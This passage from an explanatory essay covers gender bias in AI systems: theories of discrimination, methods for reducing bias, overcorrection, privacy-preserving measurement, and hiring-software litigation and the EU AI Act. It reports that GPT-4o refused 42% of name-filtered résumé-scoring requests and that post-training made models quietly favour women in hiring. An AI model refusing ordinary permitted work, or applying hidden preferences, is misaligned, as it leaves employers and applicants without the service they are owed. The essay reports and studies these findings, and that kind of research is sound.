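Schauer himself doesn't think employers should be free to use gender this way. In a passage that Eidelson quotes, he describes bans on sex discrimination as the "mandated underuse of gender-based generalizations", which compensates for people's tendency to exaggerate and overuse them. Ana's model uses the true rate for women, 70%, so nothing is exaggerated. But overuse is still a problem, because software makes it easy to apply the same generalisation to every applicant, even where better evidence is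 available.

### Control over one's own life

Whether Ana stays is largely her own decision. Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) argues that treating someone as an individual means respecting her as an autonomous person, not avoiding generalisations. This suggests that an employer should give weight to what she has chosen to do with her life. The model instead uses other women's choices as the best guide to hers. The governor of Salta made a cruder version of this mistake when he called girls "predestined" to become pregnant.

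Every prediction about behaviour anticipates someone's choices, including one based on Ana's own record. But she made that record and can add to it, whereas she can't improve her score by becoming a man. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer evidence about a person's own conduct, although it doesn't settle what an employer should do when that evidence is poor.

### Adding to past injustice

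The average may itself result from unfair treatment. Women might leave the company because managers give them worse assignments, or because their partners leave most of the childcare to them. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that we have a moral reason not to make the effects of such injustice worse. An employer or lender "compounds" an injustice when two conditions hold:

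- It takes the injustice, or an immediate effect of it, as a reason for its decision.
- The decision deepens or prolongs the harm.

Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. The higher price may be actuarially correct, since abused women are more likely to die, but it adds a financial cost to the woman's injuries. She applies the same reasoning to a lender that rejects women for low incomes that result from unfair pay. Even without proof of what caused the pay gap, the lender has a reason for caution if the best evidence points to injustice.

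Hellman's principle is only one reason among others. She accepts that an employer also has good grounds for wanting skilled staff, and that the principle may change decisions only at the margin. But she thinks it is strong enough to stop the insurer from charging the abused woman more.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. He imagines a wealthy Black immigrant who has suffered little racial injustice but loses an opportunity because of an average that reflects such injustice. The decision doesn't add to an injustice she suffered, yet it seems wrong for much the same reason as one that does. Ana's case raises a similar doubt, because the women whose departures lowered her score may have faced obstacles that she never did. Eidelson also mentions a minimum height for prison guards, which the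 US Supreme Court treated as a possible case of indirect sex discrimination, even though women's average height is not an injustice that the rule could compound.

He thinks the main problem is the pattern itself. When women mostly hold lower-status jobs, employers use gender as a clue to ability. Women who expect rejection may then invest less in their careers, which makes the clue more accurate. In Ana's company, the 70% could fall because ambitious women saw no future there. This argument would apply even if the predictor always chose the people who would perform best, and even if the pattern had arisen innocently.

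It also depends on what a remedy achieves. In one of Eidelson's examples, a bank relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages. If many of them then lose their homes, the change could make inequality worse, and the stricter criteria would be better. The weakness of his approach is that it gives Ana little personal ground for complaint, since she deserves a place mainly because admitting women like her would improve the pattern. Hellman can at least say that a woman with a damaged record has been wronged herself.

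### Should a model mirror the world or correct it?

To a statistician, bias usually means systematic error, and Ana's score contains none. Many critics of AI use the word more broadly. Hellman separates data that injustice has made inaccurate, such as a sexist manager's ratings, from accurate data about the results of injustice, such as women's lower pay. Better measurement can correct the ratings, but it won't close the pay gap. Writing about race and crime in *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that all prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in an unequal society any method will carry the inequality forward.

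People who want models to mirror the world have good arguments. A woman preparing for a salary negotiation needs to know what employers pay, and a government can't plan childcare using figures that assume fathers and mothers do equal amounts of it. Hiding a gap can also make it harder to prove. And if a model is corrected, someone has to decide what it should show instead. A developer whose model shows equal numbers of male and female surgeons has made a judgement that users may not share or even notice.

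The argument for correcting an AI system's output is that people act on it. Employers can use a forecast that women will leave as a reason not to train them, and a chatbot whose training data reflects the pay gap can advise women to ask for less. Pictures of surgeons can also influence who imagines becoming one. Leaving a gap uncorrected is also a choice, and it favours the people who already benefit from the gap.

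The company can avoid part of the conflict by separating its prediction from its decision. Eidelson cites economists who advise decision-makers to keep the most accurate prediction and change how they use it, for example by setting different thresholds. The company could report that women leave more often, find out why, and still give them half the places. Image generators can't separate the two, because the picture is the final product. A sensible developer might show the real proportions when a user asks for a realistic picture of today's surgeons, and more variety when the user wants a surgeon for a story, but would still have to decide what an unspecified request means.

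### What does swapping a gender measure?

The argument so far treats Ana's gender as one fact about her, which a tester could change while leaving the rest of her file alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object to separating sex from its supposed effects, think this picture is mistaken. In their Berkeley example, the direct effect of sex on admission to mathematics would be:

P(admitted, if we set sex to female and department to mathematics) − P(admitted, if we set sex to male and department to mathematics)

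The calculation depends on "modularity", the assumption that an analyst can change one causal link without disturbing the others. For sex, the assumption is that being a woman would mean the same thing if women and men applied to mathematics equally often.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to show the difficulty. The Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Catholicism doesn't cause that authority the way a thrown rock causes a window to break. If every Catholic rejected the Pope and attended a synagogue on Saturdays, we would be studying a different religion. They argue that the association between men and mathematics is similarly part of the social meaning of sex.

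They support this with a thought experiment about attached earlobes. A professor who rejects applicants with attached earlobes is irrational, and perhaps unkind, but nobody would campaign against earlobe discrimination, because the trait has no wider social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and into badly paid work, rejecting them would become a different kind of wrong. Sex discrimination is especially serious because sex already has that kind of social meaning.

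According to the paper, paired tests still work as experiments in which researchers change one detail about a person and watch how a decision-maker responds, but they don't isolate the effect of sex alone. Changing "Mark" to "Mary" on a résumé also changes what readers associate with everything else in it. A two-year career break may look like childcare under her name and unemployment under his, so the same words can mean different things on the two résumés.

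Testers therefore have to make their own moral judgement about which differences a fair employer should ignore. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest diagrams of what makes up a social category, to show what people disagree about. Unlike these diagrams, a paired test would give an auditor a number to compare across models, which is a good reason to keep using it for the narrower question of whether a signal of gender changed the output.

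### Misgendering as a failure of recognition

Misgendering can be wrong even if nobody loses a job or is refused a loan because of it. People depend on others to recognise who they are. Most women and men receive that recognition without asking, but a trans woman whose bank's software keeps calling her "sir" has to argue for it. On Moreau's account, this may deny her equal standing. Hellman could call it demeaning if it treats her identity as pretence, and Eidelson could object that the bank ignores her authority over her own life.

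An honest mistake about someone's gender is less serious than a refusal to correct it. A chatbot that guesses someone's pronoun wrong and then corrects itself causes some discomfort, but a company that offers only two gender labels and no way to change them has decided whom it will recognise.

Some people object that "he" and "she" describe sex, so choosing between them on that basis is not an error. They may add that nobody should have to affirm a belief about gender that they reject. This argument from conscience is stronger for a human speaker than for software, which has no beliefs. The owners of the company that makes the software might still object to the wording it produces on their behalf.

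### Gender identity and sex

People who think systems should go by gender identity argue that a person's own account of their gender is more reliable than a form or a classifier. Most systems need only information about how to address someone. Recording a trans person's sex at birth can also out them.

Supporters of recording sex argue that some needs depend on the body, whatever a person's identity. They also want to detect discrimination tied to female bodies, such as when a hiring tool penalises employment gaps caused by pregnancy. Some believe that certain women-only services exist because of risks or disadvantages connected with sex, and that admitting people by gender identity defeats the services' purpose.

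Using sex for a physical purpose is different from using it to guess someone's character. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman gives the example of the Virginia Military Institute, which may set different training requirements for women and men but may not use sex to predict who has the will to succeed there. Medical uses need care as well. In *Sex in the medical machine*, Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025) warn that algorithms can entrench "bioessentialism", roughly the habit of explaining differences between the sexes by biology alone.

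The two views are compatible when a system asks for the particular fact it needs.

| Purpose | What the system needs | Do the views conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a customer | The person's preferred form of address | Rarely |
| Inviting people to cervical screening | Whether the person has a cervix | No. Some women have had theirs removed, and some trans men have one |
| Checking a lender for discrimination | Sex and gender identity, from people willing to give both | Mostly about privacy and which question comes first |
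| Admitting people to a women-only service | A rule about whom the service is for | Yes, when a trans woman applies |

More detailed records wouldn't settle the last case, because Giggle could have stored Tickle's sex at birth and her gender identity in separate fields and still had to decide whether to admit her. The provider has to justify its admission rule by the purpose of the service. A private counselling group for survivors of violence, a sports team and a social app may need different rules.

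### Favouring women to offset past bias

Each theory on which Ana's rejection is wrong can also support giving women some advantage. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks favouring a group that is worse off differs morally from harming it further. Hellman says her principle explains why many people think employers should prefer slightly less qualified applicants from historically disadvantaged groups. Eidelson thinks affirmative action and bans on discrimination serve the same end, because both change the pattern. If Ana's company takes 50 women and 35 of them stay, the next group of women will have 35 managers as evidence that they can succeed there.

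The main objection to giving women preference is that a man who loses his place has usually done nothing wrong. Other people committed the injustice, and the woman who benefits may have suffered little from it. Eidelson concedes that such policies often miss the people who are worst off, since those people rarely come close to qualifying. Preference can also backfire if it puts people in jobs they are badly prepared for, or leads colleagues to doubt women who would have succeeded without it.

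These objections are weaker when an employer adopts the preference openly, limits it to close cases and drops it once it has worked. The language models that favour women in hiring tests meet none of those conditions. Employers may not know about the preference, and applicants can't challenge it. In the Japanese test, it extended to nursing and secretarial jobs, which women already dominate. Favouring women there would strengthen the pattern that Eidelson wants to break.

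## Methods for reducing gender bias and their side effects

Recent language models may favour women in hiring because developers tried to make them fairer. Most methods for reducing bias have some side effect of this kind. A developer can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished model, but an employer that rents a commercial model can change only what it sends to the model and how it uses the answers.

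### Changing the training data

Collecting more examples of a neglected group improved the smile detector that missed women's smiles, but more examples can't correct biased labels. Balancing the numbers can also make bias worse, and in one of the four liver disease models it widened the gap in missed illness.

Another method is to add gender-swapped copies of sentences to the training data. For every sentence like "The engineer finished his report", the developer adds "The engineer finished her report", so that the job no longer predicts the pronoun. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), such copies cut the gap between a classifier's accuracy for men and for women from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7, while overall accuracy fell to 95.6%. The paper's own, more elaborate method used a language model to write the extra examples and left a larger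 gap of 1.9 points.

Swapping also works on language models' training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. Models of two sizes then showed a smaller accuracy gap between sentences that fitted a stereotype and sentences that contradicted it.

As in a paired test, the developer has to exclude texts that make no sense with the gender swapped. Swapping "he" and "she" does not help non-binary people unless the developer adds copies with other pronouns.

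### Penalties and separate thresholds

Training normally reduces the average error. A developer can add a penalty for treating groups unequally:

quantity to reduce = average error + λ × (gap between the groups' error rates)

The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily training penalises the gap in error rates. In the dating site's software for spotting fake profiles, version A had an average error of 6.2%, but its error rate was 44 points higher for non-binary people than for everyone else. Version B had an error rate of 8% for both groups. With λ = 0.1, version A scores 6.2 + 4.4 = 10.6 and version B scores 8.0. Lower is better, so training now favours version B. For every 1,000 profiles, the site avoids 20 errors on non-binary people's profiles and makes 38 more on women's and men's. The site also has to know which training profiles belong to non-binary people.

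Developers can also retrain a language model to unlearn stereotypes. A common test, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped continuation of a text to one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal is 50%. The test also measures how often the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one. The method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) lowered the preference for stereotypes by 12 to 16 points in four models and changed the preference for sensible continuations by at most 1.4 points.

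Using separate thresholds for women and men does not require retraining the model. In the blood test example, a lower threshold for women cut their rate of missed illness to the men's level but flagged more healthy women. The method requires knowing each person's sex when the decision is made, and it works only for systems that produce a score. American law forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for women and men in employment tests.

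### Removing names

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested two fixes that are open to any employer: deleting the applicant's name and telling the model to ignore gender. They took 60 real American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them into the standard Japanese format. They then added 12 pairs of male and female first names, all with the surname Sato. Each candidate applied for a high-status job (finance manager or doctor) and a lower-status one (secretary or nurse). Five models scored every application from 1 to 10 under three conditions: with the name visible, with an added instruction, and with the name removed. That made 43,200 requests:

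60 résumés × 24 names × 2 jobs × 5 models × 3 conditions = 43,200

With names visible and no instruction, women scored 0.162 points higher on average. This is about the gap that would result if the woman scored one point higher in one pair in six and the scores were equal in the rest. It could still affect who makes a shortlist when many applicants have similar scores. GPT-4o had the strongest preference relative to the spread of its scores, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model without a significant preference.

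For the third condition, a filter replaced each name with a placeholder. This removed 0.135 points of the 0.139-point gap the researchers reported in this part of the analysis. The result was inevitable because the two versions of an application differed only in the name. The more useful findings are that the filter caught every name and that GPT-4o refused 42% of the filtered requests. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a conflict between the placeholder and GPT-4o's safety filter, and they left the model out of the results for this condition. An employer that used GPT-4o this way without checking for refusals could have no score for about two in five applicants.

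Real résumés contain other clues to gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* started with 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of women or men from four ethnic groups. Language models identified the intended gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980. An F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, résumés with additions associated with Chinese and white men did best, though the gender differences within each ethnic group were fairly small.

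Removing names could therefore delete the clue that helps women and leave others that help men. The size of this risk is uncertain because the researchers chose stereotyped details, such as building custom PCs on men's résumés and baking pastries on women's. Most real résumés would give weaker clues.

### Telling the model to ignore gender

In the Japanese study, the instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women still scored 0.137 points higher than men, compared with 0.162 without the instruction. That drop was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 0.07 points. The gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but grew in Llama 3.3. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better.

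Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions meant to reduce bias when language models screen job candidates, ranging from a one-line reminder about discrimination law to a long statement on fair hiring. The instructions failed once the researchers added a company description. With the description included, asking commercial models to reason briefly before answering eliminated the bias, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The detailed results concern race, but the pattern for gender was similar. An employer that tests an instruction on one job advertisement can't assume it will work on another.

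An instruction meant to reduce bias can also change decisions about all candidates. Gerszberg and colleagues added a sentence about the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, asked the models to explain their answers, or did both. Neither addition reduced bias consistently. Asking for an explanation made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. With one of these prompts, a Llama 2 model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. These models are now old, but *Small Changes, Big Impact* also found that asking newer models for an explanation could widen the gaps between groups.

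Some studies of prompts are more encouraging. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of research up to July 2024, covers 24 studies. Seven of them tried to reduce bias, four through prompts, and six of the seven reported smaller disparities. The reviewers warn that studies without a positive finding are less likely to be published, so the true success rate may be lower. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that the best prompts did little damage to the quality of a model's writing. But nearly every occupation remained associated with the same gender, whichever prompts the researchers used.

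### Removing gender from word vectors

Developers with access to a model's internal numbers can try to remove gender from them. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this in 2016 for word embeddings. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word's list of numbers, or vector, from the other's, and found the direction that the differences had in common. For a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of its vector that lay along this direction:

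new w = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction with length 1, and w · g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with g = (1, 0) and "nurse" = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · g is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). A final step stretches the vector back to length 1, which gives (0, 1), so "nurse" no longer leans towards either gender.

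Words such as "mother" kept their gender. An optional further step made neutral words equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", but it erased some useful differences between the paired words. For example, to "grandfather" an old building means to exempt it from new rules, but "grandmother" has no such meaning.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the bias could still be recovered from word vectors edited to reduce gender bias. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender leanings before the edit and had a program sort their edited vectors into two groups, which matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A second program, trained on 1,000 edited words, correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of another 4,000, down from 98.3% before the edit.

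The edit changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but barely changed its relation to other words. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so a hiring model could still learn to treat such words alike and score them all lower. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed these indirect associations, but they mainly measured bias along the gender direction they had just removed, so the edit looked like a complete success.

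### Editing a language model

Karvonen and Marks applied a related edit to four open models while the models were assessing résumés. They compared the models' internal numbers for men and women in a set of artificial examples to find a gender direction. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint between the two groups:

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

The vector v holds the model's internal numbers at one point in the text, u is the gender direction, and b is the midpoint between the averages for men and women along that direction. If men average 3 and women average 7, the edit sets everyone to 5. Setting everyone to 0 instead badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials. The researchers made a similar edit for race and applied both edits at every word and in every layer of the model.

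The edit reduced bias where instructions had not. In the realistic tests, the remaining gaps in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced racial bias when the only clue to a candidate's race was a historically Black college, a case where removing names would not have helped. The table shows two side effects.

| Model | General knowledge score, before and after | Candidates accepted in realistic tests, before and after |
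|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. If the edit had only raised one group's rate to that of another group of equal size, closing even a 12-point gap would have raised the average by only 6 points. The actual rise was 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone. Employers that rent a closed model, such as GPT-4o, also can't use the method, because they can't access the model's internal numbers.

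Karvonen and Marks measured decisions but did not test whether gender could still be recovered from the edited models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this in Llama 2 7B with edits that tried to switch the gender encoded in the model's internal numbers. A newly trained classifier could identify the original gender 78.1% of the time before any edit and 89% to 99% of the time after edits by existing methods. The paper's own method lowered that rate to 63.3%, but it also reduced the accuracy of identifying people's professions from the internal numbers by 6.7 percentage points.

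An edited model can also remove the gender from a sentence but keep the insult. In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), an edited Gemma model answered the claim "Boys are careless" with "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility."

Reducing one kind of bias may worsen another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten small models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession in turn. They scored each result on StereoSet with a formula that rewards both sense and neutrality:

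score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a fix brings S to the ideal 50 but lowers L to 70, the score drops to 70, because the loss in coherence outweighs the reduction in bias.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while scores for other kinds of bias became significantly worse in 31.5% of comparisons. The most effective method, which rewrites a small part of the model, reduced the preference for stereotypes in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for instructions. The largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters, and the damage tended to be greater in smaller ones, so it may be milder in today's leading models.

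### Overcorrection

A fix overcorrects when it reverses a bias or erases differences that matter. In the best-known case, in February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and of women as US senators in the 1800s, although no woman joined the Senate until 1922. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

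The episode is the opening example in Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, which argues that fairness research often treats any difference between groups as a fault. Of 37 existing tests for language models, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. The researchers wrote 16,000 questions, and in about half of them the right answer depends on the group (for example, only men are subject to the American military draft). They found that asking a model to reconsider its answer and avoid bias could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) replies that the models may have learned the differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to answer in one step. It recommends having the model work out whether the difference matters before answering.

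In hiring, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 22 biases in favour of women and none in favour of men. It suggested that safety training might have overcorrected, and proposed comparing a model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made that comparison for ten pairs of models. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% from a low starting point, with their lead in selection rates over otherwise identical men growing from about 3% to about 13%. The penalty for disabled candidates also grew, by 152%.

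This is good evidence that post-training strengthens the preference for women, but it doesn't fit the idea that developers overcorrected a preference for men, because the models already leaned slightly towards women on average. Before post-training, everything in an application also had little effect on their choices. Post-training increased the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%, so part of the growth in the gender gap may come from the models learning to choose between candidates at all.

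A model can favour women overall and still stereotype them. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. After each of the three stages of post-training, the odds that the model made the character a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the original version. If the original had written about women half the time, the final version would do so 76% of the time. Post-training made women more common across occupations but didn't change which jobs the model linked to them.

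The first increase is less certain than the later ones, because the original version had to be given a differently worded request. Gadhia and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training text from the first stage. It contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too few to explain the shift, and it linked most of the 15 occupations with men. Balancing the pronouns in that text would probably not have prevented the change.

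### Measuring bias against queer people without exposing them

A developer usually needs to know which people are gay or transgender to test whether a system treats them worse, but recording this information can endanger them. Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* (2026) warns that organisations may miscategorise people, reuse their data for other purposes or fail to keep it secure. Mishandling data also makes later measurement harder. After the dating app Grindr shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer users disclosed their status.

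The simplest way for an organisation to collect data on gender and sexuality is to ask people, explain how it will use their answers and let them refuse. The answers are more reliable than a guess from a face or name. But people who feel safe are the most likely to answer, so the results can miss the people the system treats worst. The organisation also ends up with a list that hackers can steal or a court can demand, and no such list is safe where homosexuality is a crime.

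Privacy-preserving methods try to measure a group without identifying its members. In one of the oldest, randomised response, each person secretly flips a coin before answering the question "Are you queer?" On heads they tell the truth. On tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users are queer. About 375 of them will say "yes", and so will about 2,375 of the others, so only 14% of the people on record as "yes" are queer. Half of all answers are random, and a quarter of all users will say "yes" for that reason alone, so the developer can still estimate the total:

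queer users = 2 × (number of "yes" answers − a quarter of all users) = 2 × (2,750 − 2,500) = 500

This protection makes the result less precise. Suppose the system makes errors on 100 of the 500 queer users (20%) and 950 of the other 9,500 (10%). Applying the same calculation to the 1,050 users with errors gives an average estimate of 100 queer users, but a single estimate could fall anywhere from about 45 to 155 by chance. The developer might see no disparity, or one much larger than the real one. A small organisation could not use the method. A hostile government might also consider a 14% chance that someone is queer reason enough to investigate them.

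Community-led testing can avoid collecting personal data. Queer people and specialists write the test cases, as Chang and colleagues did with specialists in LGBTQ health. These testers can catch mistakes a developer wouldn't think to look for, such as a model advising a trans man to freeze his sperm. Partnership on AI also wants affected communities to help set the standards for fairness tests. But the results depend on who takes part, and a group of gay men may overlook problems that affect trans women. Invented cases also can't show how often a bank's model wrongly rejects its real queer customers.

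The best choice therefore depends on the system. The developer of a chatbot or résumé screener can learn a lot from invented cases without putting anyone at risk. A lender or hospital that wants to know its actual error rates needs data from real people, and would have to convince them that answering is safe.

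## What the law requires and who is answerable

Few laws require developers to use any of these methods or specify which to use. Discrimination law mostly concerns what happens to people, and it is usually enforced only when someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan complains.

### One screening tool in court

The invented employer from earlier uses a model that marks applicants down for career breaks, which make no difference to performance. Equal numbers of women and men passed the skills test, but the model picks 50 of the 500 women and 200 of the 500 men. A rejected woman who passed the test could bring two kinds of claim.

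A claim of direct discrimination would probably fail, because the model has no gender field and would give a man with her file the same score. Such claims are easier when someone has written a discriminatory rule into the software. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of automatically rejecting women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant got an interview after reapplying with a later birth date. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

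Indirect discrimination fits the invented case better. In the United States the woman would have to identify a specific practice, show a disparity and show that the practice caused it. The disparity is large:

women's selection rate / men's selection rate = 10% / 40% = 0.25

The employer may reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. European law similarly allows a practice that is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This employer could point out that using career breaks raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that figure measures agreement with the old managers, not who does the job well. Even if an American court accepted the defence, the woman could win by showing that the employer had refused an equally good practice with less effect on women. Using only the applicants' test results would be a strong candidate for such a practice.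 If the employer has time for only 250 interviews, it could draw lots among the 500 people who passed.

A real applicant doesn't have the full figures that make all this easy. She knows only that the employer rejected her. She may not know that software scored her application, let alone which features it used or how many men got through.

The law makes some allowance for claimants who can't see how a decision was made. An American claimant who shows that the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis may challenge the process as a whole. In 1989 the European Court of Justice ruled in the *Danfoss* case that an employer with a completely opaque pay system must prove the system is fair once women show that they earn less than men on average. In 2012 the court held that a rejected applicant, Galina Meister, had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's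 refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

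American job discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday was any of these. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued that July, let an amended version go ahead. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers, but that it could be an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged.

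Lin's main reason was that otherwise nobody might be answerable. She imagined a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and without agent liability the vendor wouldn't be liable either. She also cited an older case in which an outside administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher retirement payments than women. Lin wrote that under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

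She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case is about unequal effects. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, those claims survived because the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, made it plausible that the software was reacting to something other than Mobley's qualifications. Plausibility is a low standard, and the ruling did not find that the software discriminates.

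The case now includes claims of sex discrimination, though accounts differ on this and no court has yet tested any evidence about women. The original complaint alleged discrimination only by race, age and disability. In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add three people and claims of sex discrimination under federal and California law, and the court found good cause for the late change. This history comes from *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of Lin's order of 22 June 2026. The law firm Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* also lists sex among the claims that have survived.

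The June order also let the California claims proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin held that under California law, an agent can be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable. On 6 July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By then, more than three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the tools discriminate against anyone.

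Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its technology considers only job qualifications. Considering only qualifications doesn't rule out indirect discrimination, because, as the employment lawyer Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, job applications contain plenty of proxies for gender.

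### Why the evidence is hard to get

On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold the bias test data the plaintiffs had sought, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the judge found Workday had not waived legal privilege by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. They advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that privilege can protect it too.

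The rule has a sensible purpose, since a company may be less willing to test for bias if its opponents can use the results. But it also lets a vendor advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say that bias harmed them.

The plaintiffs also asked for data on people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. The judge denied the request because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's filings about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

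Besides secrecy, slow work by lawyers can delay a case. In her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 and had not sent any subpoenas. The case may involve hundreds of millions of applicants, which would be a lot of work for any legal team.

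### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on companies before anyone complains. It classes certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including screening job applicants, targeting job advertisements, scoring creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as Spain's VioGén does, are also high-risk.

The developer of a high-risk system must check its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. An employer that uses one must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, but most private employers don't have to. For a large company, the maximum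 fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, which also banned nudification tools, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and public services. A system already on the market by then is exempt from most of the duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. The Act's bans, such as the one on inferring sexual orientation from biometric data, have applied since February 2025.

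The EU's AI Act doesn't replace equality law, so an employer that follows the Act can still lose a discrimination case. The Act gives a rejected applicant no compensation, but it would mainly help her get evidence. She could ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. A national equality body could demand the developer's documents and, if those weren't enough, ask for technical tests. The Act also lets developers use sensitive data, such as sexual orientation, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

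Other European law already applies. The Dutch and French decisions on Meta's job advertisements relied on equality law alone. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation. That same year, the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence about AI systems and to prove that the systems caused harm.

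### Federal retreat and state rules in America

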